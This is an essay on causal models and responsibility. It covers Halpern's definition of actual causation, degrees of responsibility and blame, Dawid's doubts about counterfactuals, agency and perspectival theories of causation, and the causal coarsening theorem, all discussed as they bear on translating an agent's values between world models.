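A coarse model has three variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, and whether the bottle shatters. It shatters if either of them throws. When both throw, removing only Suzy's throw doesn't save the bottle, so her throw isn't a cause by itself, and neither is his. Removing both throws does save it, so the two throws together are a cause. Halpern calls each throw "part of a cause", and the model treats Suzy and Billy alike.

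Halpern then adds a variable for whether each rock hits the intact bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, and Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's doesn't hit. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we remove Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still hits, whatever else we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause or even part of one.

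The definition also helps with the case of Ann and Ben, who both voted for a harmful motion that needed only one vote. If both were following a third person, neither vote was decisive, but the two votes together were a cause and each was part of it. If Ben was copying Ann, her vote was a cause and his was not part of any cause, because only she could have stopped the motion. Some people would still hold Ben partly responsible in the second case.

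Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of actual causation is the right one, and thinks the best he can do is show that a definition is useful. In some of his examples, his own definition gives a plausible answer only with added assumptions about what is normal.

### How an abstraction loses the cause

Suppose an agent's new world model includes the hits and its old one doesn't. The state map keeps the throws and the bottle and drops the hits. In the new model, the bottle shatters if Suzy throws, or if Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, which is the same as shattering if either throws. So every intervention on the old model, whether it forces or prevents any combination of throws or sets the state of the bottle directly, has a counterpart in the new model with the same effect. But Suzy's throw is a cause only in the new model.

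Requiring the models to agree on counterfactuals as well would not fix this. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) defines abstraction in this stricter way, requiring the map to carry the detailed model's whole distribution over counterfactuals to the coarse model's. The stricter condition is useful because, as a version of the hierarchy theorem in *Neural Causal Abstractions* shows, agreement on interventions almost never guarantees it. But if we consider only interventions on the throws and the bottle, the rock-throwing models meet this condition too. They agree in every case about what would have happened to the bottle had either person not thrown, but the coarse model leaves out the route from throw to broken glass.

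Strong abstraction, as Beckers and Halpern define it, would reject the coarse model. The coarse model has no variable for whether Billy's rock hits, so their rule treats an intervention that makes it miss as no intervention. But if Billy throws, Suzy doesn't, and the intervention makes his rock miss, the bottle survives in the detailed model and shatters in the coarse one. Under Halpern's definition, this combination shows that Suzy's throw was a cause. An agent that wants to keep such causes can insist on strong abstraction, but it would then have to give up many useful coarse models. Beckers and Halpern leave open whether actual causation can apply across models.

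Adding variables can also change a correct verdict. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. Either alone would have burned the forest down, so each is part of a cause. We can add a variable that is 1 if the match starts a fire without lightning, and have the forest burn if there is lightning or this variable is 1. The equations then have the same form as those for the rock throwers, with lightning in Suzy's place, so lightning becomes a cause by itself and the match is no longer part of any cause.

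Halpern regards this as a feature, because the choice of variables shows what the modeller cares about. That is reasonable when someone builds a model to ask a particular question, but riskier when an agent adopts a new model because it predicts better. The arsonist could lose his share of the blame even though lightning and matches affect forests as they did before. The agent needs a reason to think that the added variable describes a real difference in how the fire started, as the variables for the hits do in the bottle case.

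### Degrees of responsibility

Unlike actual causation, which is all or nothing, responsibility seems to come in degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the event decisive. An event that isn't a cause has degree 0. They use an earlier version of the definition of causation, under which each voter on the winning side is a cause.

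If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other people must switch before the result is 6 to 5 and a single vote can change it, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6 to 5, no other changes are needed, and each of the six winning voters has degree 1. These degrees don't add up to 1, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that they don't behave like probabilities. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the degrees match, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

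An agent needs only the actual votes and the voting rule to calculate these numbers. When outcomes follow a known rule without chance, interventional facts and a record of what happened are enough. They are not enough in the case of the two drugs, because the treatment's degree of responsibility for the death is 0 if the drug is inert and 1 if it is two-edged.

The degree of responsibility also depends on the model. Suzy's degree is 1/2 in the coarse model, because her throw becomes decisive only after one change, which is that Billy doesn't throw. It rises to 1 when the model includes the hits, because holding Billy's miss at its actual value doesn't count as a change. Chockler and Halpern add that one might refuse to consider a case in which Billy's perfectly accurate throw misses, and her degree would then return to 1/2. An agent that penalized people in proportion to their responsibility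 could double Suzy's penalty by switching from the coarse model to the one with the hits.

### Blame

Responsibility depends on the facts, including facts that nobody knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected before it acted. They imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. But if each thought he was as likely as anyone else to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

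The beliefs used to assess blame need not be the agent's own. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a lethal drug with no idea that it is dangerous. His blame is 0 relative to what he believed. A lawyer could argue that he should have read about the side effects, and his blame is high relative to what he would have believed if he had.

Blame is an average of degrees of responsibility, so it also depends on counterfactuals. Three doctors who would predict the same results for every trial can therefore differ in their blame for giving the drug. One who is certain that the drug is inert has blame 0. One who is certain that it is two-edged has blame 1/2, since there is an even chance that the patient lacks the gene and will die because of the drug. One who thinks the two models equally likely has blame 1/4.

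### Blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, take a different approach. They compare the probability of a bad outcome φ under the action a that the agent took with its probability under an alternative a′:

δ = max(0, P(φ | do(a)) − P(φ | do(a′))).

Suppose someone can pull a lever. If he doesn't, six people die. If he does, five of them still die, and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. If we ignore any burden of pulling the lever, he is blameworthy for not pulling it to degree 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for each of the other five.

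This calculation uses only the effects that the agent expected, or should have expected, from each option. For the doctor, δ is 0 with either drug, because giving it doesn't change the probability of death. A translation that preserves interventional states could therefore preserve this basic form of blameworthiness, as long as it also preserves what the agent believed and which options it had.

The full definition reduces blameworthiness when the alternative was costly. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but few people would blame him for doing nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner multiply δ by

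(N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N,

where c is the cost of an action and N, which must be larger than any of the costs, sets how much they matter. If dying costs Bob 90 more than doing nothing and N is 100, his blameworthiness falls to 0.1. An agent with several alternatives has the highest degree that any of them gives.

The cost term is harder to translate than δ. An action's cost is calculated by taking the world as it would otherwise have been and giving the cost variables the values they would have had under that action. This combines the results of two actions in a single case, and interventional facts may not determine which results of one would occur with which results of the other. The problem disappears if the utility of the costs adds to the utility of everything else and the costs affect nothing else of value. Comparing two actions then requires only the difference in their expected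 costs.

Intention raises the same difficulty. Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Louis intended to kill Rufus, because he wouldn't have planted the bomb if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, but he didn't intend to kill Sibella, because he would have planted it even if it made no difference to whether she died. To test this formally, we imagine that Louis doesn't plant the bomb but Rufus meets the fate he would have met if Louis had. If the bomb is certain to work, we know what that fate is. If chance plays a part, the result may depend on the joint distribution of the outcomes of planting and not planting.

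Merging variables can also change which outcomes count as intended. In one version of the trolley problem, a trolley is heading for five people, and someone diverts it onto a loop where it hits one man and stops. If the model has separate variables for the impact and the man's death, the person who diverted the trolley intended the impact, and the death was a side effect. If an abstraction merges the two into a single variable, that person intended the death as well.

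Blameworthiness alone also misses cases that many people would condemn. In an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith. If he had not, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. Jones's poison is an actual cause of the death, and Jones intended to kill. But if Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died whatever Jones did, so Jones's blameworthiness is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable because, in practice, nobody could be certain of Black's success.

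Groups cause a related problem. If each of many fishermen justifiably believes that the others will overfish, each has a low degree of blameworthiness when the stocks collapse, although together they could easily have prevented the collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest assigning blame to the group first and then dividing it using Chockler and Halpern's degrees, which makes the account depend on actual causation again.

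The psychologist Fiery Cushman found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the actor's state of mind, but also consider what the act caused when they decide on punishment. So an agent limited to interventional states could keep many of its views about which acts are wrong, but its views about who deserves punishment are more at risk.

### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid has long argued that researchers rely too freely on counterfactuals. He objects that data can't settle claims about how the same person would have fared under two treatments. If the inert and two-edged drugs give the same results in every possible trial, it is fair to ask how they differ and why an agent should preserve the difference.

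Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, use a lawsuit to distinguish two kinds of problem. More than three thousand women claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. A woman deciding whether to take Lipitor needs to know her chance of developing diabetes with it and without it. Both are probabilities of future events and don't require counterfactuals. A woman who took Lipitor and developed diabetes is uncertain only about whether the drug caused the disease.

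On this account, counterfactuals are unnecessary for choosing actions but necessary for assigning causes afterwards. Dawid and Musio think that the causes assigned remain partly arbitrary, and that observing more variables can reduce the arbitrariness but not generally remove it. Dawid's position therefore supports the view that responsibility needs more than interventions, though he holds it reluctantly. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) he accepted that some counterfactual logic seems unavoidable for assigning causes, and in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) he said, "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me."

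Bareinboim and colleagues reply that once a structural causal model represents a situation, every counterfactual has a definite value in it, even if no one can measure that value. So counterfactuals are meaningful if the world has the mechanisms the model describes. But if U is only a mathematical stand-in for chance, there may be no fact about whether this patient would have lived. Tian and Pearl accept that hidden deterministic relationships are no longer a good approximation in quantum mechanics, where randomness may be intrinsic.

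A stronger reply is that data can settle some counterfactuals. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who chose to take a drug. The manufacturer dismisses claims about what would have happened to him as "purely metaphysical". In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. Among patients who chose for themselves, half took the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of them died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who refused it.

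We know from the trial that 14 in 1,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. Half of all patients refuse the drug, and 28 in 1,000 of those refusers die, which accounts for all of the deaths expected without it. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and the probability that it was necessary for Mr. A's death is 1. Neither the trial nor the records alone could establish this. The numbers are invented, but the example gives an agent another reason to keep "do nothing" among its interventions, because what people choose for themselves can reveal how they would have responded.

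Researchers can test some counterfactuals with experiments. Mr. B refused the drug and survived, and wants to know whether he would have died had he taken it. Researchers could give the drug to a random sample of people like him, as long as their susceptibility hasn't changed in the meantime. They can't do this for Mr. A, who is dead. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* shows which counterfactual probabilities researchers can calculate from experiments and a causal graph, and which no method can calculate from that information.

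These methods still can't distinguish the two drugs unless someone finds the gene. An agent could respect Dawid's objection by basing its values on the bounds on PN rather than on PN itself. Agents that agree about every intervention will calculate the same bounds, so this part of the target stays canonical. Courts have often done something similar by holding a manufacturer liable when its product more than doubles the risk of a disease. Without confounding, doubling the risk makes the lower bound on PN 1/2, so any larger increase meets the standard of "more probable than not". For the patient in our example, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the agent would have to decide how to treat a doctor who may have killed her or may have made no difference.

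## The view that causation depends on an agent's standpoint

The two sides in the dispute over the doctor disagreed about what would have happened to one patient, but both assumed that any causal influence ran from the drug to the death. Some philosophers think that even this direction depends partly on who is judging. On their view, people think about causes because they have to decide what to do, and a creature in different circumstances could sort the same events into causes and effects differently. Two agents might then disagree about who caused a harm without either being mistaken, and a translation between their world models would have no single verdict to preserve.

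### Causes as means to an end

In 1993 the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that an event A causes a separate event B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They stated this in terms of agent probabilities. The agent probability of B given A is the probability that B would occur if someone chose to make A happen (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On their view, A causes B if this probability is higher than the ordinary probability of B.

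For example, low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms, so a falling barometer predicts a storm. But if someone turns the needle by hand, at a time that has nothing to do with the weather, a storm is no more likely, so the needle doesn't cause storms. The test also gives the expected answer for the matching votes, since a free vote by Ann makes Ben more likely to vote the same way only in the model where he copies her.

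Menzies and Price compared causation with colour. According to one theory, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in standard conditions, so the concept of red involves a human response. They thought the concept of cause similarly involves people's experience of acting. One objection is that there would then be no causes in a world without people. Price (2014) recalls in *Causation, Intervention and Agency* their reply that sunsets were red before anyone could see them, because we judge their colour by our own standards. We can apply our concept of cause to the distant past in the same way.

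Menzies and Price doubted that causal concepts could vary in the way that colour concepts might have if human eyes had evolved differently. They thought an agent with greater or lesser powers than ours would still extend its concept of causation beyond what it could control, and so would recognise the same causal relations. The only exception they allowed was a being that could think but not act, like the intelligent trees imagined by the philosopher Michael Dummett. A passive predictor is in much the same position as these trees.

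### What a deliberator holds fixed

Price came to think that causal concepts could vary more than this. In *Causal Perspectivalism*, Price (2005) argues that they depend on the viewpoint of a deliberating agent. He describes this viewpoint with a simple model in which the agent divides all matters of fact into two groups.

- *Options* are what the agent takes itself to be able to decide. Some are under its direct control, such as pulling a lever, and it can achieve others indirectly, such as stopping a tram.
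- *Fixtures* are everything else. They include whatever the agent knows, or could find out, before it chooses.

An agent can't treat the same fact as both something it could learn in advance and something it is about to decide. People have memories and records of the past but not of the future, so they treat the past as fixed. When they imagine acting differently, they keep the past the same and let the future vary, so effects seem to come after their causes. Price takes this idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

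He then imagines creatures in a region of the universe where entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, increases in the opposite direction in time. They would probably remember what we call the future and deliberate about what we call the past. Where we say that A caused B, they would say that B caused A. Price thinks neither side would be wrong. He compares "cause" with "foreigner". Foreigners are real, but who counts as one depends on which side of the border the speaker comes from.

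The philosopher James Woodward gives a more familiar case. A patient dies because she has no antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city would have saved her if he had arrived with some, but we don't usually say that his absence caused her death, because we don't regard his visit as a serious possibility. In Price's terms, we treat the stranger's behaviour as a fixture. Someone who treated it as an option would say that his absence caused her death.

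### The argument against a common target

The threat to value translation can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. What counts as a cause depends on an agent's standpoint, meaning what it holds fixed and what it treats as open.
2. Agents with different standpoints can reach conflicting verdicts about who caused what without either being mistaken.
3. A canonical target can't include any agent's standpoint, because it has to serve every agent.

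Therefore, no canonical target can settle who caused what, and values that depend on this have nothing to be translated into.

This goes further than the problem of the two drugs, where an agent might lack the evidence to choose between two causal models. More evidence wouldn't help here, because the agents could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about the causes.

### Interventions without agents

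Woodward denies that causation depends on an agent's standpoint. He points out that a free action can be a poor test of cause and effect. Suppose an experimenter looks up the air pressure and freely chooses to set a barometer to match. The reading still predicts storms, although it has no influence on the weather. Or suppose a doctor freely gives patients a useless drug, and they recover because being treated makes them feel better. Taking the drug is then correlated with recovery, even though the drug itself doesn't cause it.

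What matters is how the action fits into the rest of the causal structure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward gives four conditions for a process I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

- I alone determines X and overrides its usual causes.
- I doesn't affect Y by a route that bypasses X. The useless drug fails this condition.
- Nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X. The experimenter who copies the air pressure fails this one.
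- I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except for any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

None of these conditions involves people or choices. If a gust of wind moves the barometer's needle and meets all four, it counts as an intervention just as a deliberate act would. A claim that X causes Y can therefore be true in a world where agents never existed.

Price accepts that not every free action is an intervention. He compares learning this to learning that shop lighting can change how a tie looks. People learn when to distrust their first judgments of colour, but the concept of colour is still based on how things look. But he denies that "intervention" could refer to only one set of natural processes. Woodward's four conditions for an intervention use the word "cause", so a creature whose time ran backwards could accept them all and apply them in the opposite direction.

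DeWitt (2026) defends Woodward in *Pragmatist Realism about Causation*, arguing that Price's case rests on an unacceptable premise and that human concerns can determine which relations we identify as causal without making those relations depend on our perspective. In roughly the same way, hikers' interests explain why a trail map shows footpaths and omits sewers, but they don't affect where the footpaths go. If DeWitt is right, two agents may want to keep different causal facts in translation, but they need not disagree about any of them.

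### Is the definition circular?

Critics also object that agency theories are circular, because to bring something about is to cause it. Menzies and Price replied that people can learn what it is to bring something about without first having the concept of a cause. Children learn this by doing one thing and so achieving another, just as they learn what "looks red" means from samples.

Price now prefers a different answer. He wants to explain how people came to think and talk about causes, which requires that our ancestors were agents but not that they thought of themselves as agents. He concedes that agency can't explain what causation is made of, since that would be like saying that bricks are made from a special kind of brick.

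Woodward's account is circular too, since his conditions for an intervention mention causes. He argues that the circle is harmless because a researcher can use some causal knowledge to gain more. To check whether I is an intervention on X with respect to Y, the researcher needs to know what causes I and whether I affects Y by a route that bypasses X, but doesn't need to know whether X affects Y.

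On either account, an agent translating values can't start with a model that contains no causal facts and derive them all from the idea of an action. For the target to preserve causal distinctions, it must contain some causal information from the start.

### Earthquakes and other causes beyond our control

Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but nobody can move the plates. Menzies and Price therefore had to explain how friction could count as a means of producing an earthquake. They answered that seismologists can build artificial simulations of moving plates. The real plates resemble these simulations in certain basic features, which Menzies and Price described as non-causal, so we infer that the same relation holds for the real plates.

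Woodward objects that small models often look right but behave differently from the real thing, because processes that hardly matter in a laboratory can become important at the scale of a continent. A good model has to involve the same causal processes as the tectonic plates, and this resemblance is itself causal. Asking what would happen if people could move the plates doesn't help much either. The very early universe was too hot for atoms to exist, and it is hard to know what to imagine when we suppose someone was there to intervene.

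Woodward's own account faces a version of the problem. The moon causes the tides, but any physical process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides directly, for example by bringing another massive body close to Earth. A process that did this would not be an intervention under his conditions. Woodward replies that an intervention doesn't have to be physically possible. We can use Newton's theory to work out how the tides would respond if only the moon's pull changed, and he thinks this is enough to support the causal claim.

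Price answers that both theories must extend a concept from familiar cases to remote ones, and that the agency theorist can also use whatever principles Woodward uses to do this. He thinks the agency theorist is better placed when the extension breaks down. Suppose two wormholes connect us to a distant region, and a clock sent through one runs backwards relative to a clock sent through the other. Which events in that region we could use to control which others would depend on the wormhole we had taken. Price sees no reason to think that one of these answers must be the correct one.

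An agent that judges responsibility needs to extend its concept of causation in a similar way, even to judge ordinary cases. Woodward distinguishes three kinds of agent. The simplest learns only what its own actions achieve. A more advanced one recognises that the same relations hold when others act, and the most advanced recognises them even where nobody acts. The simplest agent couldn't express a concern about whether Ann influenced Ben, because neither vote is its own action. A target defined only by the translating agent's options would have the same limitation.

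### How much agents can disagree

The premise that agents can disagree about causation without either being wrong is most plausible for creatures whose time runs backwards, and much less plausible for agents that remember the same past. Those that can run experiments on Ann's and Ben's votes, or learn the results, will agree about whether Ben copied Ann. An agent that replaces its world model doesn't normally start remembering the future, so its standpoint gives it no reason to change its view of who copied whom.

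The stranger case is closer to everyday disputes about responsibility, but the disagreement is shallow. Everyone accepts that the patient would have lived if the stranger had brought antibiotics. They disagree only about whether this possibility is serious enough to make his absence a cause. Woodward admits that this brings a little subjectivity into his account. Two agents could resolve the confusion by listing the possibilities each takes seriously, although moral expectations may affect which ones they list.

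### Near, far and simultaneous

Ismael (2015), in *How do causes depend on us?*, agrees with Price that facts about human beings explain why our causal concepts have the direction they do. She disagrees with his comparison between "cause" and words such as "foreigner" or "near", because anyone who can use "near" knows that what is near to one person may be far from another, whereas people use "cause" well without suspecting that it depends on anyone's position in time.

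Ismael asked students and friends how they would describe Price's reversed creatures. Some said that causes would run backwards for the creatures, others said that the creatures would merely be using the word "cause" strangely, and most had no strong view. She concludes that ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter, because nobody has ever needed to talk to such creatures.

She prefers a comparison with simultaneity. In relativity, whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the observer's motion. People talked about simultaneous events for centuries without knowing this, and physicists discovered it by studying the world, not the meaning of the word. An account of this kind combines an underlying structure that is the same for everyone with a frame of reference that turns it into a particular observer's description.

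For causation, Ismael finds both parts in Pearl's work. The underlying structure consists of relations between variables, and the frame is the choice of which variables are exogenous, or set from outside the model, and which are endogenous, or determined within it. Suppose a ball falls for one second and gains about 10 metres per second. If v₁ is its speed at the start and v₂ its speed at the end, then

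v₂ = v₁ + 10, or equivalently v₁ = v₂ − 10.

If we treat the starting speed v₁ as exogenous, we ask how the final speed v₂ would change with it, and influence seems to run forward in time. If we treat v₂ as exogenous, influence seems to run backward. The relation between the speeds is the same in both cases. People usually treat the earlier variable as exogenous because they need to know what their actions will lead to.

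This is harder than the ball example suggests. Ismael notes that we can't obtain a causal model from the basic laws of physics just by choosing a direction in time, and philosophers still disagree about what else is needed. In *The practical arrow*, a 2022 commentary on her work, Price argues that we can learn from physics how to predict the consequences of our actions, but that to explain why we can't affect the past, we must also appeal to our own temporal orientation as agents. *Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism* (2021) adds that even from our ordinary perspective, there may be hidden cases in which an intervention makes a difference to the past. A translator therefore needs to know more about an agent's standpoint than its direction in time.

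### Recording the standpoint

A judgement that depends on a standpoint can still be translated. Suppose a passenger on a train says her suitcase is at rest, while someone on the platform says it is moving at 30 metres per second. Both are right, and each can work out the other's answer from the speed of the train. Similarly, "it is raining here" depends on where the speaker is, but a listener who knows the speaker is in Lisbon can restate it as "it is raining in Lisbon".

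We can treat causal verdicts in the same way. Let w be a description of events and their relations in terms that all the agents share, and let s be a standpoint. The verdict is then a function V(w, s). If an agent with the standpoint s₀ has a utility function U over verdicts, its translated utility is

U(V(w, s₀)).

Another agent can calculate this from a different standpoint, as long as it can describe both w and s₀. Here s₀ is a *recorded standpoint*. The premise that a canonical target can't include standpoints is wrong, because the target can contain w and a rule, the same for every agent, that gives the verdict for each s. The direction of causation is then no more of an obstacle than velocity.

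An *untranslatable standpoint* is one for which this fails. This can happen because the agents share no description w rich enough to determine the verdict, or because the new model cannot describe s₀.

*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives some idea of what a record would have to contain. It considers variables so abstract that it isn't clear what intervening on them would mean. For example, whether income affects life expectancy may have no definite answer until someone specifies how income changes, since winning a lottery and working longer hours could have opposite effects. Once we specify which elementary actions count as interventions on each variable, the causal relations become well defined. The record must therefore include these actions, although the framework doesn't explain why some actions are more elementary than others.

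The record must also include the boundary between the agent and the world. Pearl has remarked that if a model includes the whole universe, interventions disappear because nobody is left outside to carry them out, and causality disappears with them. Other writers dispute this, since one can still imagine the universe in a different state and calculate what would follow. But if an agent adopts a model that includes itself and no longer marks which events were its own choices, the agent may lose the boundary that its old causal judgments relied on.

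Milburn and Shrapnel (2020), in *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, describe a standpoint in purely physical terms. They imagine a machine that fires particles at a small energy barrier. High-energy particles cross the barrier and never return, while low-energy ones bounce back. The machine records what it fires and what returns, and gets a reward for each particle that returns. It learns that firing low-energy particles brings them back and starts firing mostly those. An outside observer without access to these records sees only that the machine now sends less heat across the barrier.

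Milburn and Shrapnel hold that causal relations are relations between the machine's records, so they exist only from the machine's standpoint. But the records are ordinary physical states, with nothing specially human about them. This suggests that a translator could record that standpoint if it can read the machine's memory. If it has only an outsider's description, the causal distinctions are already missing from what it has to translate.

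In *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025) regard every causal model as one subject's imperfect representation, and say it makes no sense to ask for the one true model. Two subjects can share causal knowledge if their models have a common abstraction that respects interventions. One subject's knowledge passes into the abstraction and from there into the other's model. Subjects without a direct link can communicate through intermediaries, but each intermediary filters the knowledge it passes on.

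A common abstraction makes translation possible, but the translation loses anything the abstraction leaves out, and a message may change depending on who passes it on. Recording the original agent's standpoint alongside the shared description avoids these problems.

### Should the standpoint move with the agent?

Recording a standpoint doesn't settle which standpoint to use after the agent has changed. Suppose someone tells a robot to keep it warm "here" and then carries the robot into the next room. The instruction could mean the original room or wherever the robot is. Ismael finds the same ambiguity in Price's definition of an effect, which refers to "an agent's perspective". This could mean the perspective of whichever agent is judging, or ours.

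Keeping the old standpoint is the safer choice if the agent's direction in time changes. Otherwise the agent would reverse its views about who harmed whom without learning anything new about the people involved. Keeping it is less attractive if the agent becomes more powerful. Suppose an upgrade lets the agent deliver antibiotics to any patient within an hour. From its old standpoint, its failure to send them is a fixture and doesn't count as a cause of anyone's death. Most people would say that its responsibilities had grown with its powers. To translate the agent's values, we have to decide which parts of the standpoint to keep and which to update, and we can't derive that decision from either theory of causation.

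### Which theories block translation

Menzies and Price's original theory poses little threat to translating values between world models, because it allows all agents to recognise the same causal relations. Woodward's theory requires a record of which possibilities each agent takes seriously, and Ismael's requires choosing which variables are exogenous and which are endogenous.

Price's later view is harder to classify. According to Ismael, he thinks it is generally misguided to look for objective conditions under which causal claims are true. But he describes the reversed creatures in terms that they and we could both accept, such as the direction in which entropy increases, so his view still seems to allow a shared description w. His earlier paper *A Neglected Route to Realism About Quantum Mechanics* calls it "objectively true that from our perspective, we can't affect our past". A recorded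 standpoint preserves truths of this kind. Even the wormholes need not be an exception, because the record could include which one the agent would use.

Other concepts involved in responsibility may be harder to translate. Ismael describes a spectrum with spatial concepts such as "near" at one end, where much remains the same for everyone once we remove the speaker's position. Causation is somewhere in the middle. At the other end are concepts such as cruelty, revenge and the value of a dollar, which make sense only within human practices. Without those practices, little is left for a different kind of creature to recognise.

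Suppose an agent wants to punish cruel acts more severely than merely harmful ones. It could keep track of who caused the harm by recording a causal standpoint as a list of variables and actions. But to record the standpoint from which an act is cruel, it might need a detailed model of how people live, what they expect from one another and what they find humiliating. A new world model that described people only as collections of cells could include every cause of an injury without giving the agent any way to tell whether the act that caused it was cruel or was surgery.

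## When passive prediction loses causal distinctions

Much of the case against basing values on prediction rests on examples such as the matching votes, where a passive observer can't tell different causal situations apart. A defender of prediction could reply that such examples are rare, and the theorem Shalizi cites in *Prediction Processes* seems to support this reply. It implies that observation almost always separates inputs to a system, such as the treatments a doctor might give, if they have different effects. Passive data would then usually keep too many distinctions rather than too few.

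### Two ways to group inputs

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, asked which features of an image cause a viewer's response. They group images in two ways. The observational partition puts images x and x′ together if the response T is equally likely after an observer sees either one appear:

P(T | x) = P(T | x′).

The causal partition puts them together if the response is equally likely when an experimenter chooses the image:

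P(T | do(x)) = P(T | do(x′)).

In their example, two hidden coins determine which bars appear in an image. The first adds a vertical bar and separately makes the response more likely. The second adds a horizontal bar, which causes the response. An observer finds four groups of images. The response never occurs with neither bar, occurs about a third of the time with only a vertical bar and about two thirds of the time with only a horizontal bar, and always occurs with both. An experimenter who sets the bars directly finds only two groups, because the response rate is 0.83 with a horizontal bar and 0.17 without one, whether or not there is a vertical bar.

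A smaller example is a hospital with three treatments, a, b and c. A fair coin, H, determines whether a patient's illness is severe (H = 0) or mild (H = 1). Severe patients get a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and mild patients get them with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Severe patients recover with probability 0.2 under a or b and 0.4 under c. Mild patients recover with probability 0.8 under a or b and 1 under c.

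| Treatment | Share of its patients with mild illness | Observed recovery rate | Recovery rate under intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

Treatments a and b have the same effect, but b looks better because doctors give it mostly to patients with mild illness. The observational partition separates all three treatments. The causal partition merges a with b, so it is a coarsening of the observational partition, formed by merging whole observational groups.

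### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

The theorem concerns a hidden factor H, an input X and a later outcome T, each with a finite number of values. H can affect both X and T, and X can affect T, but T can't affect X. The theorem also uses a confounding partition, which groups two inputs together if they are equally likely under every value of H. *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (Chalupka, 2017) gives the corrected theorem, which applies to all the joint distributions of H, X and T that have a given causal partition and a given confounding partition. Within that set, the distributions whose causal partition is not a coarsening of their observational partition form a subset of measure zero.

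In exceptional cases, the observational partition merges treatments with different effects. Suppose treatment c is slightly less effective, so that the chance of recovery under it is 0.35 + 0.6H. Its observed rate and its rate under intervention both fall to 0.65. The observed rate for b is also 0.65, so the partition merges b with c, although b's rate under intervention is only 0.5. It still separates a from b, even though they have the same effect.

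This merger depends on the exact share of patients with mild illness. If that share is p, the observed rates are

b: 0.2 + 0.36p / (0.2 + 0.4p)

c: 0.35 + 0.6p.

The two rates are equal only if (2p − 1)(4p − 1) = 0, so p must be exactly 1/2 or 1/4. If p is 0.6, the rates are 0.69 and 0.71, so observation distinguishes the treatments again.

The general proof works in the same way. Chalupka holds fixed how the input depends on H and how the outcome depends on H and the input, and varies only the probabilities of H. Two inputs with different effects then have equal observed rates only if those probabilities satisfy a polynomial equation. He shows that some probabilities don't satisfy this equation, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of inputs, so the exceptions combined still have measure zero. Averaging over the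 quantities he held fixed completes the proof.

### What a merger in the records shows

The 2014 paper held the observational partition fixed instead of the other two. Chalupka credits Jiji Zhang with finding an error in an earlier version of the theorem. The correction matters to anyone who has already looked at the data. If we know only that b and c have the same observed rate, nearly all the models that fit this fact give them different effects, because equal effects would require a second coincidence. Measure alone therefore gives no reason to think that inputs with the same observed rate have the same effect.

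Chalupka assumes that the world contains high-level causes, such as temperature, whose effects don't depend on the underlying details. If so, many inputs have exactly equal effects, and equal rates in the records are more likely to come from those equal effects than from numbers that happen to cancel. He acknowledges that his method assumes the "coincidental" cases away. The assumption is reasonable for gas molecules, but an agent that relies on it when judging people needs a separate argument for it.

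The theorem also doesn't guarantee that grouping inputs by their observed rates will simplify much. If we fix no partitions, almost every distribution gives each input its own observed rate. The observational partition then merges no inputs, and any causal partition is trivially a coarsening of it. In *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025) extend the theorem to continuous outcomes by sorting them into bins. They point out that the causal partition may also be trivial, if every input has a different effect.

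### Which groups to merge

Extra distinctions do less harm to values than missing ones, because a utility function can always assign the same value to two groups. But the agent can't tell from the records which groups deserve the same value. The hospital's records also fit a second model with no hidden factor, in which the treatments themselves produce recovery rates of 0.35, 0.65 and 0.70. They also fit a third model, in which the treatments do nothing and there are three kinds of patient, each of which always gets its own treatment and would recover just as often without it. The causal partition has two groups in the original model, three in the second and one in the third.

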